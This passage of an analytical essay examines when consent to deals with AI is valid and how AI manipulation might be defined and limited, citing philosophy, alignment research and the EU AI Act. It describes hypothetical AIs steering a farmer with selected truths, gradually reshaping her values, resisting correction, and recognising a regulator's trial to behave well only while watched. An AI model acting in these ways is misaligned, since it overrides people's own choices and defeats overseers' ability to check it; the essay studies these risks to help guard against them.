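So far, consent has mattered as evidence that a deal is good for the farmer, and that evidence has proved unreliable. But consent also gives permission. If she sells her land for half its value because she is tired of it, the buyer may take the land even though she made a bad deal. A voluntary-choice system relies on this permission, since it entitles an AI to whatever people agree to give it, so it needs an account of when agreement gives permission.

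### What makes consent valid

Medicine has the most developed account of when consent counts. *Can AI be Consentful?* (Pistilli and Trevelin, 2025) describes how physicians once thought it right to hide most things from their patients, and how the medical atrocities of the Second World War helped produce the opposite rule. Consent is now valid only if the patient is competent to decide, has adequate information and understands it, and agrees without coercion.

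The farmer can meet all three while the AI steers her. She is a sane adult who has run a business for thirty years. The AI has given her the whole contract and checked that she understands each clause. Nobody has threatened her, and if she refuses, she keeps the farm.

The three conditions cover the option in front of her and her state when she decides, but not how that option came to be offered. That omission is reasonable in medicine, where the disease largely determines the options and the surgeon hasn't tested four thousand descriptions of the operation on a model of the patient. One could stretch the second condition, adequate information, to include why the AI made this offer, in these words, on this evening. But a full explanation might run to thousands of pages, and a short one might not help if the review of nudges mentioned earlier is right that telling people about a nudge makes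 no difference.

Pistilli and Trevelin mainly discuss consent to an earlier step, the use of personal data. People can't foresee what their data will reveal. The retailer Target sent a teenager advertisements for baby products because her purchases suggested she was pregnant, which her father didn't yet know. The farmer may have let an AI keep her accounts without guessing that they would show when she was most likely to sell. If she changes her mind, a company can delete her records, but it is very hard to remove what a trained model has already learned from them.

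According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), medical ethicists widely accept the further condition that nobody has manipulated the patient, but they agree far less about which influences count as manipulation.

### Four accounts of manipulation

An AI that wants the farmer's zinc might make only true statements and honest offers, but choose each one because it expects that to make her more likely to sell. The main accounts of manipulation differ on whether this AI is manipulating her, and each runs into problems with some other case.

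*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines online manipulation as using information technology to influence someone's decisions covertly, by exploiting weaknesses in how she decides. An influence is covert if she isn't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it. The AI's influence probably fits this definition, if trusting a one-sided selection of facts counts as a weakness. The farmer knows that the AI wants zinc, but she can't see the thousands of facts it left out, or why it mentioned her bad back on a wet morning.

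But some manipulation is completely open, as Klenk (2021) points out in *(Online) manipulation*. A father can stop his adult daughter from visiting New York by repeatedly telling her that her parents will be sick with fear. Klenk also imagines an expert in online advertising who sees more and more ads for baby products as her 30th birthday approaches. She knows exactly how the targeting works, yet she begins to doubt that she wants to stay childless. If manipulation had to be hidden, an attempt would no longer count as manipulation once the victim saw through it, and the obvious policy would be to make victims more alert. An AI could also escape the charge by telling the farmer that it had picked its words for their effect on her. Telling her might barely reduce that effect, since a warning and labels hardly reduced the influence of Salvi's chatbots.

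The philosopher Robert Noggle proposed in 1996 that a manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the ideals for them. A belief falls short if it is false, and an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation. Attention falls short if too much of it goes to something that matters less to the choice. This explains how someone can manipulate others with true statements. An AI that talks to the farmer about hail every morning, and never about her daughter, tells no lies but gets her to pay too much attention to hail. Nagging is harder to explain this way. A teenager who asks for a new phone forty times a day doesn't give his parents any false beliefs, but many people would call this manipulation. Noggle has since widened the account to include pressure that gets people to act against their own better judgement.

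Even the wider version may not cover an AI that chooses surveys the way the prosecutor in Kamenica and Gentzkow's example chose his test. Every farmer who sells has an accurate estimate of her chances and acts on her own best judgement, so she doesn't fall short of any ideal.

*Fifty Shades of Manipulation* (2015), by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, calls an influence manipulative to the extent that it doesn't "sufficiently engage or appeal to" people's capacity for reflection and deliberation. His *Defining Manipulation* (2025) describes manipulation as influence that doesn't respect this capacity. A counterexample in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is dressing up for a job interview. One good suit gives the interviewer almost no rational basis for a conclusion about the applicant, but calling this manipulation seems odd.

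Under Sunstein's account, much of what the AI does isn't manipulation. The most persuasive instruction in Hackenburg's experiments was to supply facts and evidence, which appeals directly to deliberation. The farmer could reflect for a month on what the AI told her, and the AI might have predicted what she would conclude. But the word "sufficiently" in Sunstein's account allows a stricter reading. He says that people can complain of manipulation when they haven't had a fair chance to decide on their own, and 37 true claims that all favour selling may not give the farmer that chance.

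Sunstein also counts some true statements as deception, such as a seller telling a naive buyer that a house has needed no repairs for ten years when it will clearly need many in the next six months. A rule against deception would therefore prohibit more than a rule against lying, but it would still allow a selection of facts that left the farmer with no false beliefs.

Klenk's own account, which concerns the influencer, holds that someone manipulates if he aims to get another person to do something and doesn't care whether his method shows her any reasons she has to do it. One way to check is to ask whether he would have used the same method if it had shown her no reasons. The AI manipulates by this standard, because it mentions that her roof needs replacing only to make a sale more likely, and it would have played her a sad song if that had worked better. The prosecutor does too, since he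 chose his test for its effect on convictions. So does an AI that has no opinion about the farmer's interests and repeats whatever has sold well.

By the same test, the applicant in her best suit, most salespeople, and parents who distract a small child instead of reasoning with him are also manipulative. Klenk accepts this because he doesn't think all manipulation is wrong. Of these accounts, Klenk's fits the AI best, because the others depend on features a capable AI could give up while keeping most of its influence. It could disclose its methods, keep the person's attention in proportion, and give her plenty to think about. But Klenk's account leaves open whether the AI has wronged her.

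Harm can't be the whole answer, because something seems wrong with manipulation even when it helps. The encyclopedia describes a man who manipulates a friend out of returning to an abusive partner. He probably did the right thing, but it would have been better to find another way. The philosopher Massimo Renzo thinks manipulation is wrong because it uses a person's own ability to respond to reasons as a tool for someone else's ends. This fits the AI, which needs the farmer to think carefully about what it tells her. Sophie Gibert, another philosopher, denies that manipulation is a separate wrong and thinks it is wrong only when it infringes some other right. If she is right, defenders of a voluntary-choice system must either add a right to the ones against force, theft and fraud, or accept that the farmer has no complaint.

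### Whether any menu is neutral

Hansen and Jespersen report in *Nudge and the Manipulation of Choice* (2013) that Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who defend nudging against the charge of manipulation, consider opposition to nudges a non-starter because the setting of a decision always influences people anyway. For example, a surgeon who gives both the survival rate and the death rate still has to mention one of them first.

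The argument becomes more troubling when whoever arranges the options can foresee the results. Suppose the AI knows what the farmer will do after each way it could begin:

| What the AI does | What she will do |
|---|---|
| Names a price for the farm | Sell |
| Describes a five-year lease | Lease |
| Says nothing | Keep the farm |

The AI selects the outcome whatever it does, even if it says nothing. A human buyer with the same three openings wouldn't know what the outcome would be, so he could leave it to her. The forum post *Is "Control" of a Superintelligence Possible?* presents two views and leaves the question open. In the first, a superintelligence with this much foresight and influence would make any human choice "predetermined", even if it took care to preserve the feeling of choosing. In the second, people could limit the AI, or shield their decision-making from it, well enough to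 stay in charge.

The encyclopedia responds to the argument about nudges by saying that the unavoidability of some influence doesn't excuse influencing people on purpose. For example, passengers in a crowded subway car can't avoid bumping into one another, but this doesn't entitle a man to bump his rival for a job out of the door just as it closes. The comparison is less exact for a superintelligence that would know how each of its actions would influence everyone, but it could still choose its actions for reasons other than that influence.

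A reader of the forum post called this slack. An AI with no slack would arrange for someone to sip water at 10:04:22 instead of three seconds later if this were even a billionth of a per cent better. An AI with slack could foresee what the farmer would do without acting on that prediction. It might list the options in order of price, or answer only the questions she asked. Her choice would still depend on what the AI did, but not on what it wanted her to choose. Another reader suggested that an AI might limit its own ability to predict people, out of respect for those who dislike the thought of being predicted.

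An AI with perfect foresight therefore can't offer a neutral menu, though some menus are still more objectionable than others. It also can't excuse itself, as a human seller can, by saying that it only described the options and didn't know what the buyer would choose.

### Byrnes's argument about free will

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* (2026) that the difficulty goes deeper than faulty definitions, because the ordinary idea of manipulation rests on a false picture of the will. If Bob lies to someone about what a button does and she presses it, people trace the act back to Bob's will instead of hers. The tracing has to stop somewhere, and people stop it at a will they imagine has no cause. When they learn what caused a wish, the wish seems less their own. For example, someone who knows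 that an empty stomach releases the hormone ghrelin may feel that the hormone is partly controlling her when she wants to eat.

Every wish has causes, and a superintelligence would know many more of them than people do. Byrnes concludes that "the better you're able to model someone, the less coherent is the idea" that you are or aren't manipulating them. A person balancing a pile of rocks considers what they will do if she moves one, not whether she is letting them express themselves. Byrnes expects increasingly capable AIs to see humans in much the same way.

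He adds that people tend to call influence "counsel" if they approve of it and "manipulation" if they don't. People who learn to change what others want mostly use the skill freely and call it inspiration or leadership, which is why the book is called *How to Win Friends and Influence People*. An AI that sincerely wanted not to manipulate anyone might likewise shift people's values step by step and regard this as helpful advice.

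This seems right about how people use the words, and it is a good reason not to rely on an AI's own description of what it is doing. But a concept can be useful even when people have a false theory about it. People could tell hot from cold long before they understood heat. Byrnes considers a similar comparison, noting that temperature is a useful concept even though an observer who tracked every particle could do without it. The AI researcher Abram Demski has defined an agent along these lines, as something whose results are easier to predict than its actions. For example, a novice can predict that a chess master will win without being able to guess the master's moves. Byrnes replies that a person whom an AI had brainwashed into wanting paperclips would still be an agent by this definition if they pursued paperclips cleverly.

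One of Byrnes's readers suggested a test for manipulation that doesn't involve free will. Good counsel leads people to different conclusions depending on their circumstances, while a manipulating AI gets the result it wants from whoever it talks to. In the survey example, only 30 of the 100 farmers would benefit from selling, so good counsel would lead only those 30 to sell, but the AI's choice of surveys leads 60 to sell. An AI that could get all 100 to sell would be ignoring the differences between them.

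The test needs revising because good advice sometimes leads everyone to the same choice. Anyone who hears that a bridge is down will turn back, but an honest guide would not have said so if the bridge had been standing. The result of good advice would have been different if the facts or the listener's aims had been different, whereas the AI seeking zinc pushes for a sale either way. A superintelligence could check this more easily than anyone else because it could predict what would have happened in each case. Better prediction may therefore make advice easier to distinguish from manipulation.

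This answers only part of Byrnes's argument, because the repaired test takes the listener's aims as given, and an AI could change those too, as it did when it bought the farm one field at a time. Another researcher, Max Harms, replied to Byrnes by separating plans from values. Learning that a shop has closed changes someone's plan to go there. Intense stories about the suffering of pigs may change how much someone cares about pigs, and Harms wouldn't want an AI to do that to him. The distinction is harder to apply to the pigs than to the shop, because a true account of how pigs live might be good advice even if it changes someone's values. The farmer also may not know whether her attachment to the land is a value or a habit.

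### Wentworth's reply

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, replied in the comments that a precise concept of non-manipulation probably exists, though nobody has found it. He argued that general intelligence may work by breaking a hard problem into smaller ones and giving each to a part of the mind, which may break it down again. A part working on one goal could often do better by taking over another part and changing its goal, but a mind whose parts kept doing this could never finish anything complicated. Any general intelligence built this way must therefore have some means of stopping its parts from manipulating one another. Wentworth suspects that there is one natural solution, which humans may already use without being able to describe it. He called his argument "frustratingly non-constructive" because it doesn't identify the solution.

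Byrnes answered with the example of someone who wants to look nice tonight and has ten minutes to dry a wet sweater, which the dryer's hottest setting would shrink. She still cares how she looks while she works out how to dry it. Byrnes thinks this is because the mind doesn't really have separate parts. The larger goal stays in the background while she thinks about the dryer, much as a viewer who studies one corner of a painting remains aware of the rest. Wentworth replied that the real danger is that she will become so absorbed in drying the sweater that she forgets why she began, which happens to people all the time. Byrnes agreed that it happens but thought people usually notice the failure later and learn from it.

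Another commenter gave an example that favours Wentworth. Someone who needs to buy food will happily set herself a reminder, but she won't consider making herself vomit so that she is hungrier and buys more. People seem to distinguish acceptable from unacceptable ways of influencing their own later choices without having a theory of the difference.

Even if Wentworth is right, his concept may not apply to the farmer's case. The parts of one mind serve a shared larger goal, which determines when one part has interfered with another. The farmer and an AI that wants her zinc share no such goal. She and her adviser AI do, or should, so the concept might explain what it means for an adviser to serve her faithfully. An AI that understood exactly what manipulation is would still need a reason not to manipulate her. It might protect its own parts from manipulation while using the same knowledge to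 manipulate people.

### Being predicted and deciding

The forum post *Superintelligence Can't Solve the Problem of Deciding What You'll Do* argues that a person still makes her own choice when an AI has predicted it, though Byrnes's argument may suggest otherwise. A simulation of her can show what she will decide, but the reason for the decision is still hers. The post compares this to a compiler, which turns a programmer's code into machine instructions. The instructions may look nothing like the code, but the code still determines what they do. Even if the AI had a mathematical proof that she will sell, the decision would still be hers. If she would refuse to sell after reading such a proof, no correct one can exist for the AI to show her.

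Several readers objected that this protects very little. An AI that wants her to sell can work backwards from that answer to the words that will produce it, without showing her a proof. One reader compared this to boiling a kettle, where the person who lights the stove controls whether the water boils without directing the individual molecules. The post's author answered that someone under overpowering manipulation is no longer really there to decide. On this view, a person is defined by how she would respond to all the situations she might meet, and one contrived situation reveals very little of that.

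Both sides seem to be right, since she makes the choice but the AI determines what it will be. Prediction alone takes nothing from her, just as a friend who knows she will order the fish hasn't ordered it for her. She loses something when somebody uses the prediction to choose what she sees.

The author's last point also suggests a way to judge how far a person's agreement reflects what they want. Suppose there are 100 honest ways to present a contract. One farmer would sign after 95 of them. Another would sign after only three, and the AI picks one of the three. The AI predicted both farmers perfectly, and both made their own decisions. But the first signature mostly reflects what that farmer wants, while the second mostly reflects the AI's choice of presentation. The share of honest presentations that would lead someone to sign is therefore a better guide than whether anyone predicted the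 decision. It isn't conclusive, because a contract may be hard to understand, and perhaps only three of the presentations explained it well.

### What she would conclude after ideal reflection

To tell a good explanation from a clever one, we need some idea of the right conclusion. Byrnes discusses defining it as what the farmer would decide by herself if she had unlimited time and good conditions for thinking. By this standard, an AI is giving counsel if it moves her towards that conclusion and manipulating her if it moves her away from it.

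This standard is attractive because it allows emotional appeals, surprising arguments and large changes of mind, as long as they lead where the person's own thinking would have led. It also doesn't require an uncaused will. But it gives odd results in the survey case. Of the 60 farmers who sell, 30 would have sold after ideal reflection and 30 would not. The AI used the same method on all 60 for the same reason, yet by this standard it counselled half and manipulated the other half. On Klenk's account it manipulated them all. The reflection standard seems to measure whether an influence did people good by their own values, rather than whether the AI treated them properly.

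Byrnes has several doubts about the ideal-reflection standard, though he says he hasn't thought about them much. Ideal reflection may not have a definite result, and a person given infinite time might go mad. Even if there is a definite result, it might be one nobody would welcome. He also asks what fraction of people would reach true beliefs this way. He worries that an AI guided by this standard would resist correction now, because it would follow the conclusion it expected a person to reach over the objection she was making. And he wonders whether the standard defines manipulation at all, or replaces the question with a different goal for AI.

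The order in which the farmer considered things might also change the result. If she spent her first imaginary year in town and her second on the farm, she might end up with different values than if she had done the reverse. One of Byrnes's readers thought that people have contradictory desires that don't lead to any single conclusion. This is a serious problem when the AI has changed how much she cares about the land, but less of one when she has misread a clause, since she would notice that mistake in almost any order.

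In practice, the standard would also depend on the AI being judged. Nobody can watch the farmer reflect for a thousand years, so someone has to predict what she would decide, and the best predictor may be the AI trying to buy her zinc. That AI could tell her that her ideal self would have sold, and she couldn't check. An ordinary month with an independent surveyor is a much weaker standard, but she can see how it turns out.

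Demski suggested in the comments that people could judge how their opinions change instead of judging the final opinion. He calls a change legitimate if the person would defer to it in advance. Most people expect to know more next year, so they would trust their later opinion over their present one, except when they will be drunk or someone is misleading them. They also know that if they took heroin they would enjoy it and want more, but they don't regard that future wish as a reason to start. Demski admits that which changes deserve this trust remains a big question.

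The farmer can use this test without knowing what she would eventually conclude on reflection. Before she talks to the AI, she can ask whether she would trust the opinion she will hold afterwards, given how the AI chooses its words. She might trust an opinion she formed after talking to a surveyor, but not one she formed after talking to a buyer that has rehearsed the conversation four thousand times. Judging in advance matters because, as Byrnes notes, a brainwashed person is by definition glad of it later.

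Some of Byrnes's readers went further and argued that manipulation becomes guidance if people agree to it beforehand, as they do with therapy or coaching. Another reader pointed out that some of those people later feel manipulated by their therapist or coach, because they had agreed only to what they expected. The farmer's advance agreement would have the same weakness, and if she had already been talking to the AI for a year, the AI could also have steered her decision to agree.

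## Limits that could be placed on the AI

The tests described so far leave the farmer to decide whom to trust. The system could also limit the AI before it speaks to her. Some limits only restrict how an AI may get her consent. Others add a standard that the deal or the influence must meet even if she consents, and someone has to define that standard.

| Limit | What breaks it | Standard added to consent |
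|---|---|---|
| Ignorance of minds | Modelling people too closely | None |
| Indifference | Acting in order to change her wants | None for the result, but somebody must choose what to protect |
| Do-nothing comparison | Leaving her values different | The values she would have had without the AI |
| Disclosure | Influence the AI would rather hide | None, unless her objections count |
| Waiting and undoing | Closing a deal too fast or for good | None |
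| Nudges tied to goals | Pushing her away from a goal she stated | Her stated goals |
| The EU ban | Distorting her choice and harming her | Significant harm |

### Keeping the AI ignorant of people

An AI that has no model of how people make choices can't use one to manipulate them. *Behaviorist genie*, an entry in Arbital, an online encyclopedia that Yudkowsky helped to found, describes an AI that could model rocks and machines without restriction, but could model minds only in ways its designers had approved. The name refers to psychologists like B. F. Skinner, who avoided discussing people's inner thoughts. Such an AI could still do engineering work, such as designing a very good zinc mine.

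The entry outlines two ways to limit how an AI models people. The first AI would switch to an approved, simple model whenever a problem involved modelling a mind. It would have to recognize every such problem, even when people only partly affected what it was studying, such as the price of flour. The second would run on a known algorithm that it couldn't improve, and human monitors would approve each new subject. If it tried to open a new subject involving people every second, the monitors would have 86,400 requests a day to review by hand.

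Kumar and Garrabrant's *Thoughts on Human Models* gives a subtler reason to keep the AI ignorant of human psychology. Suppose an AI designs a city's transit system, and people check whether the design looks good. If the AI knows nothing about people, a design that looks good probably is good, because the AI couldn't have aimed at their approval. If it has a model of what they approve of, it may have designed the system to pass their check rather than to work well. For the same reason, the farmer could trust her own impression of an offer more if the AI had never modelled her.

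Kumar and Garrabrant concede that keeping the AI ignorant doesn't entirely remove this problem. If people reject designs that look bad and engineers then adjust the AI, repeated adjustments gradually favour designs that fool people. They consider this pressure weaker than an AI's own search, which is plausible for a transit system that a city builds once. But an AI that makes a million offers and repeats the ones that sold effectively has a model of people's choices, so keeping a seller ignorant would also require forbidding it to learn from its sales.

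Limiting an AI's knowledge of people would also limit how much it could help them. An AI that didn't know how much the farmer wanted to keep farming would be unlikely to think of tunnelling in from the quarry next door and paying her a royalty. The AI researcher Paul Christiano, commenting on Arbital, said it would be shocking if people gave up so much usefulness for safety. He also doubted that an AI engineers could otherwise control would become uncontrollable once it started thinking about people. He thought such a bug would suggest a deeper flaw that would cause trouble in some other way. This second objection is weaker in a voluntary-choice system, which lets an AI have any goals and relies on the rules to make it harmless.

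An AI kept ignorant of human psychology might not stay ignorant, either. Kumar and Garrabrant point out that even an abstract puzzle contains some information about whoever set it, but they think an AI trained in a computer-generated world would be much less likely to learn about people than one trained on human text and video. Today's leading models learned from human text, so developers would have to train new ones from scratch. In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, Byrnes considers an AI that resembles a brilliant but socially clueless engineer, and expects that a competent superintelligence would eventually learn to understand people.

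A milder rule would let an AI predict the behavior of crowds but not of individuals. In the earlier example of a worthless product, banning predictions about individuals would halve the number of victims. It would also be easier for an inspector to check which records a company keeps about the farmer than to check what its AI understands about people in general.

### Making the AI indifferent to what people want

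An AI could know how to change what the farmer wants and still have no incentive to do it. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) shows how to train an AI this way. The AI's action can affect its reward through two paths. It can change the terms of a deal, or it can change how much the farmer cares about her land, which then affects her decision. Ordinary training rewards the AI for gains through both paths, while a path-specific objective counts only gains through the first.

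To do this, the designers calculate the reward as if her wants had developed the way they would have under some harmless default action. The AI chooses its action a to maximise the expected value of

U(a, Z(ā)),

where U is its reward, ā is the default action, and Z(ā) is the state of her wants after that default. Nothing the AI does can change Z(ā), so it gains nothing in this calculation by working on her wants.

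Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with an agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns it 1 point. The short way would earn 10, but someone standing beside a river is blocking it. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short way. The path-specific agent calculates as if the person will stay in the way, so pushing gains it nothing and it goes the long way. But if the person falls into the river by accident, it takes the short way.

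The farm example shows why that last detail matters. Suppose each field is worth £70,000 to the AI, so it gains by buying one for £65,000. An ordinary AI buys the first field partly because the sale will weaken the owner's attachment to the others. A path-specific AI doesn't count on this effect and expects to buy only one field. But the sale weakens her attachment anyway. When the AI plans again, it starts from her current wants, finds that she would now sell a second field, and makes an offer. This repeats until she has sold all five fields, even though the AI never planned to buy more than one at a time.

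The method does help when the AI would have to make a sacrifice to change her. If overpaying for the first field were the only way to start the slide, an ordinary AI might do it as an investment, but a path-specific AI would not. The designers could also permanently fix her wants at their original level in the calculation. The AI would then never offer to buy the second field, even if arthritis had made her want to sell it.

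Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their method makes an AI safe only if the protected state is stable, meaning that side effects are unlikely to harm it. In their main test, simulated systems recommended articles to simulated users, who became more interested in whatever they saw. Path-specific training slowed but didn't stop the drift in users' tastes, without meaningfully reducing the accuracy of the recommendations. Even random recommendations caused some drift.

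The designers also need to know how her wants would have developed under the default. Without further assumptions, experiments can establish this only for effects one step ahead, but a simulation can establish it for later effects too. A good enough choice model might supply that simulation. This limit therefore works best with the same knowledge that the first limit would take away.

Designers must also decide what to protect from the AI's influence, which is awkward in a voluntary-choice system. If they protect a seller's decision itself, an AI that gains only when she accepts has no reason to offer her anything. If they protect only her wants, the AI can still choose surveys that make selling look wise. They would have to protect some of her beliefs and leave others open to persuasion, so they would need to decide which kinds of persuasion are acceptable. Farquhar and colleagues call choosing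 what to protect a complicated ethical decision.

Byrnes also objects to indifference, because he wants future AIs to explain surprising truths and thinks an AI can't do that well without caring whether the listener ends up understanding. It has to notice her confusion and plan how to clear it up. But beliefs and desires are entangled, so an AI that tries to change her beliefs is partly trying to change her desires.

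This is a good objection to making every AI indifferent. For a single contract, though, it seems possible for an AI to care whether someone understands the terms without caring whether they sign. A surveyor can make sure that a buyer understands a house's damp problem without minding whether she buys it. The farmer could also get her explanations from an adviser AI, so that only the sellers would have to be indifferent. The distinction is harder to maintain when an explanation may change what she values, as a year of history lessons might.

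### Comparing her values with what they would have been

Max Harms accepts that he can't define the difference between counsel and manipulation, and proposes penalising both as a stopgap. His formula scores an AI's plan as

empowerment × similarity.

Empowerment is how much the plan increases a person's ability to get what she asks for, whatever she might value. Similarity compares her values under the plan with what they would have been if the AI had done nothing. It is 1 if the two are identical and falls towards 0 as they diverge.

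Suppose an AI that keeps the farmer's accounts scores 10 for empowerment and 1 for similarity. If it also taught her philosophy, empowerment might rise to 12 and similarity fall to 0.7. The overall score would drop from 10 to 8.4, so the AI would only keep the accounts. Harms himself calls this a bad result because it discourages harmless talk about the history of philosophy. Byrnes thinks Harms still understates the problem, because even plain facts can change what someone wants.

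The comparison can also stop her AI adviser from protecting her. Suppose a mining company is about to spend a year making her less fond of her land. If the adviser did nothing, the company would succeed, so a warning that kept her attachment intact would count as changing her values. In the worst case, the adviser would score best by weakening her attachment to the land, as the company planned to do.

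Harms suggested comparing each of the AI's actions with a very short period of inaction, such as a minute. A person's values would be nearly the same whether the AI warned her or did nothing for a minute, so the AI could warn her freely. But a minute of steering her would also hardly change her values, so an AI that passed the test every minute might still change her a great deal over a year.

One of Harms's readers proposed giving the AI an allowance of influence instead. If a person asked an AI to teach her philosophy, it could influence her only as much as such teaching usually does, and it would have to teach in an ordinary way. This would permit honest teaching, and Harms thought it might work, but he worried that an AI might use up its allowance on favours for a propagandist who paid it. The allowance could also grow as AIs did more of the teaching, because it depends on how much influence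 teaching usually has.

*Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025) proposes AIs whose overriding goal is to help designated people guide, correct and control them. This design would suit the farmer's adviser if she were the designated person. But the seller's AI would answer to the mining company, so its obedience would not help her.

### Influence that the AI would be willing to disclose

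A simpler rule is that an AI should influence people only in ways it would be willing to tell them about. The constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026 includes a similar test, which treats influence that Claude wouldn't be comfortable disclosing as a sign that something has probably gone wrong. An AI that followed the rule could hardly choose a wet morning to bring up the sale because the farmer's back hurt, since it would have to be willing to tell her the reason for its timing.

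OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026) announced a new version of the company's public description of how its models should behave, organised around five values. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that one of these, honesty and transparency, includes being truthful about what the model knows and does. Another, human agency, means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. This value goes beyond consent, because a farmer could agree to a deal that left her less able to choose the next one.

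Neither document settles the hard cases. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that many of the new examples have answers that already follow from several principles, so they don't teach a model what to do when principles conflict. According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), OpenAI acknowledges that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the text.

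Another weakness of the disclosure test is that it relies on the AI's own discomfort. An AI that saw its steering as helpful advice would readily describe it, and so would one that had no shame. A stricter test would be whether the influence still worked once the person knew about it. But much steering passes that test too. Warnings and labels barely weakened the influence of Salvi's chatbots, and the prosecutor in Kamenica and Gentzkow's model influenced the judge without hiding anything.

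A third version would ask whether she would object if she knew how the AI was influencing her. This adds a standard, which is her own. She might not mind an AI putting its best offer first, but she would probably mind if it had tried four thousand openings on a model of her. To apply this test, the AI would have to predict her objections honestly, or somebody would have to tell her what it was doing and ask if she objected. She would also need to answer before the influence had changed what she objected to.

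### Waiting, undoing and labels

Procedural rules can be applied without knowing what went on inside the AI, and they give the farmer more chances to say no. *Self++* (Piumsomboon, 2026), a design for AI assistants in virtual and augmented reality, offers several examples. An assistant may draft a plan but needs the user's approval to carry it out, and the user can reverse it afterwards. In one example, a calendar highlights the weeks a user needs for recovery and requires her to confirm before overriding her rest days.

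A waiting period works if influence fades faster than a person's own reasons do. Suppose a contract is worth −3 to the farmer, but a conversation with the AI adds 10 to its apparent value, so that it looks worth 7 that day. In Hackenburg's 2025 experiments, roughly 40% of the effect remained after a month. If the AI's influence faded at the same rate, the contract would then look worth 1 and she would still sign. After about ten months, with 15% of the influence left, as in the later experiments, it would look worth −1.5 and she would refuse. Those experiments measured political opinions, so the right wait for a land sale could be quite different.

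The effect may not fade if the AI can renew it by talking to her every morning during the wait, so the rule has to bar the AI from contacting her as well as impose a delay. A delay also doesn't help against a slow change in what she wants. A year's wait between fields would only give her more time to get used to living in town.

The right to undo a sale has the same gap, because it helps people who regret selling, and successful steering makes regret less likely. Suppose she could return the £325,000 and get her five fields back. She wouldn't want to, because by the end the fields are worth only £150,000 to her.

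The right of return is also expensive, because the AI can't dig up the zinc while she might still ask for the field back. If a field's zinc is worth £65,000 once digging starts, and the AI values money 5% less for each year it has to wait, a ten-year right of return cuts what it would pay today to about £40,000. At that price she would turn down the first sale, which she wanted and might never have regretted. Short rights of return on things that are easy to give back seem better.

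Labels are easy to add but seem to achieve little by themselves. A stronger rule would allow an AI to nudge the farmer only towards a goal she had stated beforehand, and would require it to name that goal. If the AI says, "You said you wanted to keep the house, so I've put the offers that include it first," she can check that claim. This rule adds a substantive standard without anyone else having to decide what is good for her. But an AI can still satisfy her stated goals in ways she never meant, or help her to rewrite them.

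Piumsomboon calls the design's ethics procedural rather than substantive because cultures disagree about what a self is and how independent it should be. Piumsomboon argues that visible influence prevents trickery, that a way out prevents pressure, and that support that strengthens a person's own judgement stops an AI from bypassing it. Only the last safeguard seems to address an AI that tells a person only well-chosen truths. It is also the least procedural, since somebody has to decide whether the person's judgement has improved.

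### The European ban

The European Union already has a law against manipulation by AI. Article 5(1)(a) of its AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans an AI system if all of these are true:

- It uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- Their aim or effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
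- This leads someone to a decision she would not otherwise have made.
- The decision causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

Companies that break the ban risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The words "aim or effect" make the ban broader than a rule against fraud. An AI that repeats whatever has sold well may have no plan to mislead anyone, yet it could still be banned because of its effect. Under the European Commission's guidelines of February 2025, a system can be manipulative even if no human intended it to be, for instance because it learned manipulative techniques in training. The guidelines exclude lawful persuasion, meaning influence that is transparent and respects people's autonomy.

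The AI that chooses slanted surveys might still be legal, because it leaves each farmer with an accurate estimate of her chances. A court would have to decide whether picking the survey for its effect is a manipulative technique, and whether someone with a correct belief has an impaired ability to decide. Practical guidance tends to apply only after these questions are answered. For example, one measure in the portfolio in *Developing Competency in AI Ethics* (Prégent and Grinbaum, 2026) is for organisations to correct "unacceptable manipulative practices" or restrict the AI, but someone must first recognise such a practice.

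Proof looks even harder, because a regulator would have to show what the farmer would have decided otherwise, and the best model of her may belong to the company under investigation. But a regulator can measure an effect without understanding how it works, as medicines regulators do. It could order the company to send some farmers, chosen at random, to an independent surveyor instead of the AI's, and then compare how many in each group sell. The comparison group needs good advice rather than none, because otherwise the regulator would also count the effect of useful information as distortion.

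In the survey example, 60% of farmers would sell after seeing the AI's surveys and 30% after seeing independent ones. A trial with about 42 farmers in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that large. It couldn't show which sellers the AI had misled, but the ban also covers distorting a group's behaviour. The regulator would need about 17,000 farmers in each group to have the same chance of detecting an effect of 1.4 percentage points, the average in the nudge-unit trials.

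A capable AI might recognise the trial and behave well until it was over. The regulator could make this harder by running trials permanently and not announcing who was in them, but it would still depend on the company to send the right farmers to the surveyor and report the results honestly. The company's sales records would help, because they should show a visible break if the AI had changed its behaviour for part of the year.

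Trials work best on harms that appear quickly and that everyone measures the same way, such as financial loss. If the AI spends ten years changing what farmers want, the regulator has to keep some of them away from it for that long, which becomes difficult once AIs do most of the buying and advising. At the end, the farmers who dealt with the AI may say they are glad they sold. The regulator could prove that the AI had changed them and still have no agreed standard for calling the change harmful.
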